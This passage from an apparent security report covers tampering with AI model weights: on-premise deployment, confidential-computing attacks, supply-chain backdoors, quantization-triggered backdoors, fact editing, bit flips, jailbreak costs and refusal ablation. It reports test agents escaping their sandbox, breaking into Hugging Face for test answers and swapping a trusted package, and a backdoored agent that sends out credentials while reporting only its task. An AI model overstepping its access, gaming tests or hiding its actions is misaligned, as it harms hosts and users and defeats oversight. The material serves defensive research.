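Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere also sell models that businesses can run on their own machines. The Mistral leak described earlier began with an employee of one such customer.

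OpenAI doesn't appear to give ordinary business customers its weights. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Dell to bring Codex, its coding agent, to on-premise settings, but this may not involve sharing weights, since an agent can work on local files while the model runs elsewhere. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) forbid customers from modifying software they install on their own systems and require them to delete every copy when the contract ends. If OpenAI gave a customer its weights on those terms, it would struggle to find out whether the customer had kept a copy.

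A cloud company may also host another firm's model, as Microsoft does for OpenAI and Amazon does for Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft have dropped the clause that made Microsoft OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026). Each additional host adds machines and staff that the weights must be protected from.

| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the machines | What the developer can still do |
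|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's own data centre | Gemini, connected version | The customer, on a hardware design that Google has certified | Stop the model through its link to Google |
| Isolated site | Gemini, air-gapped version | The customer or a contractor | Supply a replacement model |
| Another company's cloud | Anthropic's Claude on a platform run by Palantir, a US data company | The host | Whatever the contract and the host allow |
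| Cloud service with the developer's safeguards | OpenAI's models for the Pentagon | A cloud operator, with OpenAI running the safeguards | Update filters and end the service |

### How little a developer may control

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows how much control a developer can lose. Anthropic made Claude available on Palantir's platform in late 2024, at security levels up to "secret", according to Scientific American. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic built for national security work.

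In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms, and the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, partly because it argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. A federal judge rejected this argument in August. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), once Anthropic has supplied the model to the Pentagon or its main contractor, it can't access, change or shut down the model, or see the prompts. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud hosts test before approving.

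Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. A contract prohibits using the model for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic has no technical means to enforce it.

This evidence about what Anthropic can't do is strong because the government didn't dispute it, but it doesn't establish whether the Pentagon or its contractors can copy or alter the weights. In the wider legal dispute, an appeals court upheld a separate designation under another law in September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

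### Who could read or change the weights

Several adversaries could tamper with the weights of an on-premise copy. The customer may want a version that doesn't refuse requests, or one of its administrators may act alone. An intruder may break into the customer's network. A state may control the site because it is the customer or because the building is on its territory.

The table compares an ordinary server with one that uses confidential computing, the hardware protection that RAND's experts favoured. The last column covers filters and monitors that run outside that hardware.

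| Adversary | Weights on an ordinary server | Weights under confidential computing | External safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer | Can read and write | Can do neither without defeating the hardware | Can switch them off |
| An administrator, at the customer or a cloud host | Can read and write on the machines he manages | Can do neither, but can stop the model | Can switch them off |
| An intruder with an ordinary account | Can usually only send prompts | Can usually only send prompts | Can't change them |
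| An intruder with administrator rights | Can read and write | Can do neither, but can stop the model | Can switch them off |
| A state that controls the site | Can read and write, by order or by seizing the machines | May succeed with a laboratory and enough time | Can order staff to switch them off |

Several defences against theft work poorly when the model is on the customer's premises. Limits on outgoing data don't stop the customer from carrying a drive out of its own building, and the customer also controls the guards and cameras.

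An administrator who never reads the model's weights can also mislead its users by replacing it with an altered open model and leaving the chat window unchanged. Replacing one model with another on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Tests done before a model is approved wouldn't catch a later swap.

### Hijacking exposed models

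The best-documented attacks on models that organisations run themselves are much simpler. In summer 2026 the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the decoy received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses. Most came from people looking for models, trying stolen access keys or searching for exposed settings files.

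One group sent the decoy the full instructions for an attack agent. The agent was to use the hijacked model to plan break-ins, steal databases and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The model's owner would pay for the computing, and the attackers would stay anonymous and avoid the bans a commercial provider might impose.

These attackers used a model without permission and didn't try to change it. They ran it on somebody else's hardware and relied on black-box prompting to overcome its refusals. The decoy is weak evidence about theft of weights, however, because it imitated a service that answers questions and had no model files to find. The attackers usually targeted servers left open to the internet, which an organisation can fix without special hardware.

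### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing is meant to keep the weights out of reach even of someone who controls all the server's other software. It works in five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The customer can copy the file but can't use it without the key.
2. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a separate computing environment whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor also computes a hash of the software that it loads there.
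3. The processor signs the hash with a secret key that belongs to that chip. A checking service confirms that the chip is genuine and that the hash matches software the developer has approved. This proof is called remote attestation.
4. If the proof is valid, a key server releases the key to the weights, in a form that only that virtual machine can open.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside its protected memory and sends them over an encrypted link to the AI chip, which has a protected mode of its own.

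If a bank's administrator adds a small program that writes the decrypted weights to disk, the hash changes, the proof fails, and the key server doesn't release the key. If he instead waits until the model is running and reads the server's memory, he sees only encrypted data.

Google uses this approach for Gemini. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes models running in confidential virtual machines on the customer's hardware. Google says the system can use protected modes in Intel's processors and Nvidia's AI chips. The protection covers the customer's prompts as well as Google's weights.

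The same method can protect a filter in an on-premise copy, but not in an open release. If the developer puts the filter inside the virtual machine and includes it in the approved software, removing the filter changes the hash and the model won't start.

According to Google Cloud, the connected version of Gemini also shuts down its virtual machines if it loses contact with Google for more than 30 minutes, and they stay off until the link returns. A customer who lost permission to use the model could keep it running for about half an hour by disconnecting it. The shutdown wouldn't affect weights that someone had already extracted, and it can't be used at an air-gapped site, which has no link to Google.

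### When the attacker owns the machine

Confidential computing works better against people who control a server's software than against people who can open the server. In 2025 academic researchers published three physical attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on the protected modes of Intel and AMD processors. Each used a small device between the processor and its memory. The equipment cost about $50 for one attack and less than $1,000 for the others.

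The researchers showed that such a device could expose data the processor was supposed to protect. WireTap and TEE.fail also recovered the secret keys that chips use to sign their proofs. With one of those keys, an attacker could make ordinary software look like an approved virtual machine, and a key server that accepted the proof would release the key to the weights. TEE.fail also used forged proofs to undermine the protection on Nvidia's AI chips.

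Intel and AMD replied that their products aren't designed to stop such physical attacks, and AMD said it didn't plan a fix. Nvidia suggested reducing the risk with physical security. This is reasonable advice for a cloud company, which can keep customers away from its servers, but it is much less useful for an on-premise copy, because the person with physical access may be the customer. RAND's experts were thinking mainly of developers protecting weights in buildings they could guard. Hardware locks on open releases would have the same weakness, since every user owns the machine.

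Although the equipment is cheap, these attacks require considerable skill, control of the server's software and time alone with the hardware. They were demonstrated in laboratories, and there seems to be no public case of anyone using one to take a commercial model's weights. A bank that tried would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a supplier for a model that might soon be out of date, while a state with its own hardware laboratory would risk far less.

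Developers can make physical attacks riskier by sealing the servers, inspecting them and accepting proofs only from registered chips. If the developer discovers a forged proof, the chip's registration identifies which customer's machine to examine. But inspections require access to the site, which a foreign government or an army may refuse. For such a customer, the developer's safest choice is to withhold its most dangerous models or serve them only from machines that it or a trusted host controls.

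### When a lawful customer wants fewer refusals

A customer may have a good reason to want a model that refuses less. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, nothing in the record suggested that the CDC was unhappy with the result. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Claude Gov refuses less often when users ask it to work with classified information.

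Tampering is better defined as a change to the weights that weakens safeguards and that the developer hasn't approved. The definition used so far leaves out approval, so read literally it could include Claude Gov. But an aligned model is one trained to follow its developer's intended rules, and Anthropic intended different rules for Claude Gov's users. Anthropic also made the change itself, knew what it was and could test the result.

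An approved change can still do harm. The people whom an intelligence agency watches have no say in its contract with a developer. A developer may also give its approval under pressure. In February 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, warned that he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to make Anthropic supply Claude without its usage restrictions. Those restrictions were contractual, so removing them would not have changed the weights. But if a government forced a developer to retrain a model, the developer's own staff would change the weights to fit the government's rules. An adversary model for that case should treat the state as the attacker, even if the order is legal.

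Governments can also ask for changes outside the weights. Google reportedly agreed in April to adjust its safety settings at the government's request (Axios, *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, called the agreement "shameful" and objected that Google can't veto how the government uses its models. Loosening a filter isn't tampering with the weights, but it may give the same result to a user who wants a forbidden answer.

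OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says that the company will run its own safeguards, provide its models only through the cloud and refuse to supply "guardrails off" versions. It criticises other developers for relying mainly on usage policies. The court's findings about Claude Gov support part of that criticism, since Anthropic couldn't see or stop a breach of its policy. OpenAI's account of its own contract is harder to check from outside.

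OpenAI's approach makes the customer depend on the developer. A filter that OpenAI can update might block a legitimate request at a critical moment, which is close to what the Pentagon said it feared from Anthropic. An army that wants a model nobody else can interrupt has to guard it itself, and the developer has to trust the army not to alter it. If someone on a classified network retrained Claude Gov without permission, Anthropic would have no technical way to find out.

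## Altered copies passed on to other users

Most of the attackers described so far want a model for themselves. Others alter a model that someone else will run, so that it leaks the user's passwords, writes insecure code or gives a false answer on one subject. A developer's own staff can do this before release, and anyone who gains control of the file or publishes an addition to it can do it afterwards. This group doesn't include people who publish openly labelled uncensored models on Hugging Face, because their users know how the models have been changed.

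### From the developer to the user's machine

Everyone who handles an open-weight model between its developer and its user has a chance to alter it. Casper and colleagues point out that a more complex supply chain makes it easier for one participant to introduce a backdoor.

| Link in the chain | Who could change the weights | What could expose the change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's release | Staff, or an intruder in the developer's systems | Little, if the change comes before the developer computes the hash |
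| Publishing account | Anyone who has its password or access key | A hash that the developer publishes elsewhere |
| Hosting site | Its staff, or an intruder with write access | The same |
| Compressed or converted copy | Whoever makes it | Repeating the conversion and comparing the files |
| LoRA add-on | Its maker | Testing the model with the add-on in place |
| Download and storage | Whoever controls a mirror site or a shared drive | The developer's hash |
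| Running model | An administrator or intruder, or possibly another customer on the same chip | Checks on the machine itself; the file's hash may still match |

A few accounts make many of the compressed copies, and three of them made about half of the compressed uncensored models. There is no sign that the owners of these accounts have misused their position, but an attacker who stole one account's password could reach a large share of users.

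Account names can also mislead people. Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face* describes a researcher who registered an account in a company's name. Employees mistook it for the real one, joined and uploaded private models, which the researcher could then read and change.

### How a backdoor passes ordinary tests

An attacker who trains a backdoor into a model uses examples with and without the trigger, so the model learns to tell them apart. A tester who never supplies the trigger sees only the normal behaviour.

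In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such a backdoor into two Qwen3 agents, which are models that carry out tasks by issuing commands on a computer. The trigger was a system date in 2026. Once triggered, the model did the user's task, sent the user's credentials to the attacker, and reported only the task. It learned this omission by copying its training examples, in which the replies never mentioned the extra command, and was not explicitly rewarded for it. When the researchers put the same command into the original model's history, that model mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

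In 161 training runs on the smaller model, fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a working backdoor, and adding clean data did not prevent the backdoor. That is three times the 250 documents that made models produce gibberish in the pre-training experiments described earlier, though the two experiments differ in many ways. Someone who controls the training and can generate examples with another model could easily reach either number.

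Research on how backdoors work inside a model suggests some ways to defend against them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. It found that some internal features detect the trigger and others carry the changed behaviour. Removing some of the features that carry the behaviour suppressed the switch. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that a trigger can make a harmful request look harmless inside the model. Other words could also activate the backdoor, so a defender may not have to guess the exact trigger.

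### Editing a single fact

An attacker can also change what a model says about one subject without any trigger. Factual-editing methods treat some of a model's matrices as a kind of lookup table. An activation k, representing a subject, goes in, and an output Wk, carrying information about that subject, comes out. To make the matrix produce a different output v, the simplest edit is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

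Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, and any input at right angles to k gives the same output as before. Real inputs are rarely at exact right angles to k, so practical methods adjust the formula so that the edit disturbs other facts less.

In a 2023 demonstration it called PoisonGPT, the French company Mithril Security used a method of this kind to make GPT-J-6B name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. It uploaded the model to Hugging Face under a name one letter short of the real developer's. On a test of toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points. A general test would catch such an edit only if it included a question about the altered fact.

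An attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights directly. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) cites one such method, BadEdit, which doesn't work on LoRA add-ons.

### Changes that appear only after compression

Quantization compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a small number of allowed values. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.27 and 0.33 both become 0.3. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical after quantization.

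An attacker can exploit the rounding done by compression by making a malicious model and then retraining it to behave normally, while keeping each weight within the range that rounds to the same value. Anyone who tests the full-precision model sees normal behaviour, and compression brings the malicious behaviour back. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated this on simple kinds of compression. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, the family of formats that Ollama uses. GGUF chooses its rounding separately for each block of weights, so the attacker can't calculate the exact ranges, but approximate ones were good enough. The attacker doesn't have to compress the model, because an honest volunteer will usually do it and upload the result.

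*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues, 2026) tested English-to-Ukrainian translation models on invented military messages. After compression, the models often translated "enemy" as "ally" and the reverse. The attack survived some compression methods better than others, and an outside attacker would have to guess which method would be used, while an insider might know. The swap may have been easier to learn from invented messages than from real ones.

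LoRA add-ons allow a version of the attack that leaves the base model unchanged, so checking the base model's hash would not reveal it. Users often merge add-ons after only a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). If W is the base model's weights and BA is the add-on's contribution, the combined weights are W + BA at full precision and Q(W) + BA after compression, where Q(W) is the rounded version of W. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained add-ons to respond to the difference between W and Q(W), which anyone can calculate for a public model. One add-on was a content filter that began to pass a chosen category of forbidden material once the user compressed the base model.

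| Study | Model | Trigger | Effect of the trigger | Behaviour otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | System date in a chosen year | Sent credentials on at least 99.6% of requests | Correct command on 88–90% of requests, against 88% for clean models with similar training |
| Egashira and colleagues | Three language models | GGUF compression | Rates rose by 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests | Similar or better benchmark scores |
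| Dardini and colleagues | NLLB-200-1.3B and M2M100-1.2B | 8-bit or 4-bit compression | Swapped friend and foe in up to 85% of cases | No swaps measured |
| Li and colleagues | A public base model with a malicious add-on | Compression, plus a chosen topic | Changed the targeted decisions under five compression methods | Normal decisions at full precision and on other topics |

Unlike a backdoor triggered by a date, one triggered by compression is always active once a user has compressed the model, so testing the exact version that will go into service can reveal it. The test still has to cover the affected subject, because general translation scores might not expose a model that confuses only allies and enemies.

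### Faults in memory

An attacker can also change weights after a model has loaded. Rapidly reading some parts of a memory chip can disturb neighbouring cells and turn a stored 0 into a 1, or the reverse. In 2025, University of Toronto researchers used this attack, which they called GPUHammer, on the memory of an Nvidia A6000. A single flipped bit cut an image classifier's accuracy from about 80% to below 1%.

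Breaking a model is easier than controlling what it does, but control may not take many more bit flips. *PrisonBreak*, a 2024 paper, found that 5 to 25 carefully chosen flips were enough to make aligned language models with billions of parameters comply with harmful requests.

A GPUHammer attacker has to run a program on the same chip as the victim's model, which is possible on some shared cloud machines but not on a chip reserved for one customer. The attacker would also need to know the model's weights to choose which bits to flip. Nvidia recommends turning on error correction, which repairs single bit flips. Reloading the model from disk also restores the original weights. Someone with administrator rights can alter the weights by simpler means. A security vendor quoted by SecurityWeek says that an intruder on a rented AI server could alter a customer's weights without anyone noticing,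 but gives no example.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

Write access to a large hosting site would let an attacker alter many models at their source. In July 2026, AI agents made some progress towards gaining such access at Hugging Face while looking for something else.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to OpenAI (2026), the models ran with fewer refusals than usual and without the filters that protect its public products, so that the test would show their full ability. An unreleased research model did most of the work, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The agents escaped from their isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and broke in to get them.

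Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and credentials. OpenAI's technical report on the incident states that the agents went from one server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they reached was five datasets apparently connected to the tests.

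Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, and its published software matched the expected hashes. But the agents had found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials with write access, which might have let them replace models in those users' accounts.

Accounts differ on whether the intruders changed Hugging Face's own source code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) says that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches. A month later, OpenAI reported that the agents had modified a private repository and opened a draft request to merge the change. The request was then closed and its branch deleted. According to both accounts, no altered software reached users. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* points out that the intruders may still have had write access. Nearly all the public evidence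 comes from the two companies involved.

The agents also tried a similar attack, on software rather than model weights, inside OpenAI's own network. They replaced a trusted package in a local store with one of their own so that a test machine would run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. Nobody had told the agents to tamper with a supply chain. They did it because it might help them pass a test.

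AI agents can also make far more failed attempts than human intruders. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered achieved nothing. A human team would struggle to make that many attempts in under five days. These agents seem to have avoided doing damage, and they had no reason to alter anyone's weights. If an attacker gave similar agents a different goal, they might do damage or have a reason to alter weights.

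Defenders missed chances to stop them. OpenAI's monitoring flagged related activity on June 27, but staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. At Hugging Face, several security systems raised alarms that nobody connected in time, according to noze. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during testing.

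### Signatures, provenance tests and scanners

The hashes and signatures described earlier work well against someone who swaps a file after release, if users check them and get the correct values from somewhere the attacker doesn't control. Users can also set their download software to fetch one specific version, so that they don't automatically download a later replacement.

Neither check shows that a model is safe. A malicious uploader can sign his own work, and a compressed copy never matches the original's hash. A user who compresses the original himself doesn't have to trust a volunteer, but this wouldn't help against the attack by Egashira and colleagues, in which the attacker tampers with the original and the compression is done normally.

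Provenance tests compare the weights or answers of two models to judge whether one derives from the other. They could expose an unrelated model uploaded under a famous name, but a backdoored copy would pass because it does derive from the original. Casper and colleagues list model provenance among the field's open problems.

Backdoor scanners look for hidden behaviour directly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises tests of a Microsoft scanner that requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also recovered a working trigger for most of six models with backdoors that write insecure code, where the output varies more. It may miss backdoors whose triggers depend on context, or those that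 an attacker has trained to respond only to the exact trigger.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. Across Hugging Face's roughly 2.7 million public models, even a 1% rate would produce about 27,000 false alarms. Scanning makes more sense for a company choosing between a few models, because it could investigate each alarm.

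Some scanners produce clues for a person to investigate rather than a definite answer. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a method on a model whose backdoor responds to a marker containing the word "deployment". The method found phrases similar to the marker. None of them triggered the backdoor, but a human investigator could have worked from them.

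Other scanners examine only the weights of a LoRA add-on. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) looks for unusual patterns in how the add-on's changes are distributed, without needing a trigger or test prompts. But attackers can adapt, and according to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), the scanner PEFTGuard caught none of the add-ons made with one newer attack. Li and colleagues also made malicious add-ons whose weights looked much like those of harmless ones, and they propose testing an add-on with both the full-precision and the compressed model and comparing its decisions.

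For agents, monitoring a model's actions may work better than inspecting its weights. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that checks each command before it runs, using a small classifier and then a language model that reads the conversation. It caught every attempt to send the credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. All the malicious commands were the same, so the result doesn't show how the monitor would handle a different theft. The monitor also can't help with a model that only gives false answers, because there is no command to block.

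### Laboratory demonstrations and real attacks

All the backdoors and factual edits described here are researchers' demonstrations. There seems to be no confirmed public case of an attacker harming users through a backdoor in a language model's weights.

The clearest real attack used ordinary malware. In May 2026 a fake OpenAI repository called "Privacy Filter" reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). It included a script that stole passwords from anyone who ran it. CipherWatch reports 244,000 users, but that may count downloads, and not everyone who downloads a file runs it. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* notes that automatically scanning uploaded code could catch obvious password-stealing programs before they spread.

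The lack of known cases is only moderately reassuring. Few users test for backdoors, and a victim might blame a leaked password or a security flaw on something else. But criminals have little need for altered weights while a malicious script does the same job more easily and reliably. That could change as hosting sites get better at blocking malicious code and more users choose file formats that can hold only numbers. A spy agency might already prefer a backdoor, since it can stay inactive for months inside a model that works well.

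## How much each route adds to prompting

In late 2026, getting reliable help with weapons from the best-guarded closed models takes hours of expert work or thousands of dollars, while safeguards on some competing models have been bypassed for a few hundred dollars. How much an attacker gains from tampering therefore depends mainly on their easiest alternative.

### How hard the best-guarded models are to jailbreak

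A jailbreak is a prompting attack that succeeds. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reported that AISI's testers had jailbroken every leading system they examined, though the effort varied widely. For some models, the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about 5 hours, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content, and open-weight models were 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in its resistance, which suggests that resistance comes from the work developers put into safeguards.

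Davies was describing universal jailbreaks, which let a user carry out a harmful process that requires many exchanges with the model, not just get one toxic remark. The improvement is also uneven. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports a 40-fold difference in difficulty only for certain kinds of malicious request.

Those figures are about a year old. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under the same conditions to estimate what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300. The $14,000 is a lower limit, so an attacker with more money might still succeed. In February 2026 AISI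 had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

The newest figures come from Gray Swan, a company that runs public contests in breaking AI models and reuses the attacks as tests. According to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, an attempt to get help from GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds 1.4% of the time for chemical weapons and 2.9% for biological weapons. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, the figures are 5.7% and 6.2%. In a November contest with 24 models, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

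These rates are for single breaks. Someone who needed 30 forbidden answers, each with a 2.9% chance, would make about 1,000 attempts on average (30 ÷ 0.029), and any of them could draw the provider's attention. A universal jailbreak would cut that number sharply, but many people never manage even one break. In one set of Gray Swan's contest totals, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, an average of about 1,260 each, and only 1,179 participants succeeded at least once.

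Other tests suggest that chatbots' safeguards are much weaker. Researchers at Cisco, a networking company, got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with success rates as high as 88%, according to *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026). However, getting some information is easier than getting reliable help with a whole project.

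### What a provider can do about a jailbreak

A provider that learns of a jailbreak can change its filters or retrain the model. Anthropic asks security researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through HackerOne, a service for reporting software flaws. Anthropic notes that jailbreaks range from those that unblock only minor misbehaviour to those that make a model much more dangerous, and that developers and governments have no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is.

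Its proposed scale runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4, according to IT Brief New Zealand. The score depends on how much capability a jailbreak gives an attacker, how widely it works, how easily the attacker could use it and how easily others could discover it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing an industry-wide version with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a similar system modelled on the ratings for software flaws (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

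Tighter filters also block honest users. Fable 5's filters can block a harmless prompt if it isn't clearly safe. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, regularly gives a range of models the same 542 biology prompts. In its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), most results barely changed between early October and early November, but the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Whatever caused that increase, a provider can make a hosted model answer more or fewer prompts at any time, but it can't do this to a private copy.

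A provider also cannot see an attacker practising on another machine. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* reports that jailbreaks found on small open-weight models have worked on leading closed systems. A private copy of a model can therefore help even an attacker who intends only to prompt.

### Using tampering to predict unseen jailbreaks

Tampering and prompting often bring out the same suppressed knowledge. Che and colleagues compared them on 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each of which had gone through one of eight kinds of training meant to suppress hazardous biology knowledge, to varying degrees. They attacked each version in eleven ways and measured how much its score rose on the WMDP biology questions. Five attacks searched for effective prompts, and six altered the model's weights or internal activity.

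The defence called circuit breaking withstood prompting much better than tampering. The best version of the defended model answered 26% of the questions correctly, close to guessing. The most effective prompting attack raised this only to 28%, while the most effective tampering attack raised it to 66%. On the original model, which had no suppressed biology to recover, tampering added nothing to prompting, reaching 71% compared with 75% for prompting.

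On 64 of the 65 versions, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompting attacks. AISI then contributed a private prompting attack that most of the team had never seen, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 versions. The fine-tuning took at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and the tampering attacks generally needed less computation than the most advanced prompt searches.

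Testers can't try every prompt on a closed model before release, but the developer can let them fine-tune a copy and treat the result as a cautious estimate of what some future prompt might draw out. Che and colleagues compare this to testing a building under more weight than it will ever carry. They also used the results of four other attacks to predict a model's worst result under prompting. The correlation between prediction and result rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the four included tampering attacks. The gain is modest but useful to a developer worried about attacks nobody has invented yet.

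The evidence comes from a single small base model. In a second experiment, which used nine models and harmful requests instead of biology questions, fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting, but success at one did not reliably correlate with success at the other. Two of the five prompting attacks also used the model's weights to search for prompts, which a customer of a closed service can't do. A fine-tuned copy on a laboratory machine has no external safeguards, so the test overstates what a customer could get from the whole product. Outside evaluators would need the developer to fine-tune the model for them or give them the access to do it.

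### Holding a copy and altering it

People who run a model themselves can do more than the provider's customers, even without changing the weights. They can leave out the provider's filters, ask the same question thousands of times, and write any part of the text the model reads, including the start of its answer.

Tests on one closed model give an idea of how much the filters alone can matter. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) includes a task that asked the model to help evade the checks DNA suppliers run on orders. With the safeguards used in the public product, GPT-6.2 Astra refused every request. An early variant with the external biology filters turned off refused 2.1% of requests. After SecureBio told OpenAI, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request even without the filters.

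A thief who stole the early variant would hardly have needed to tamper with it for this task. With the updated variant, the thief would presumably have had to remove the refusals first. But SecureBio's variants shared the same underlying model, so OpenAI may have restored the refusals through instructions supplied alongside it, which a thief who took only the weights would not get.

Two 2026 studies of open models examine what a host can do without changing any weights. In one, Kuo and colleagues tested prefilling, in which the host writes a cooperative opening for the model's answer and lets the model continue. On one set of harmful requests, prefilling raised the share that an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered harmfully from 13% to 20%. The share rose from 2% to 6% for a version protected by the SEAM defence, and from 5% to 9% for one protected by TAR. Prefilling had a larger effect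 on smaller models. With 3 billion parameters, the share rose from 16% to 37% for the unprotected model and from 3% to 20% for the SEAM version.

Refusal ablation had a much larger effect on the 8-billion-parameter models. Its success rate was 85% without a defence, 73% with SEAM and 26% with TAR. Kuo and colleagues wrote this edit into the weights, so the results do not show what a host can do with an unaltered file. For these rates, a request counted as a success if any of up to 96 versions of the edit worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the rates were 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR.

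*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested two attacks on three models, two of which had special safeguards. One had safety built into its pre-training, and the other had a defence designed to ruin the model if anyone fine-tuned it for harm. The first attack combined prefilling with malicious standing instructions, and the second removed the refusal direction from the model's internal activity as it ran. Both substantially increased harmful answers. The second attack counts as tampering here, although a hash check would not detect it because the weights file stays the same.

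| What the attacker controls | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt only | GPT-6.2 Astra with public safeguards, DNA-screening task | Refused 100% |
| A model without external filters | Early variant, same task | Refused 2.1% |
| A model without external filters | Updated variant, same task | Refused 100% |
| The start of the answer | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmful requests | Harmful answers rose from 13% to 20% |
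| The weights | Same model and requests, refusal direction removed | Harmful answers rose from 13% to 85% |

The results for the two models aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an unaltered copy of the weights is most valuable when the developer has relied on filters. When the model itself has been trained to refuse reliably, most of the gain comes from altering the weights.

### A formula for added risk

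For one route over one year, the formula is

added risk = N × p × (H₁ − H₀) × s

N is the number of attackers who get access to the route. p is the chance that one of them gets a working tampered model. H₁ is the harm that attacker could then do, and H₀ is the harm they could do without tampering, by prompting, using a weaker model or not using AI. s is the chance that nobody stops them. If H₀ is as large as H₁, tampering adds no harm.

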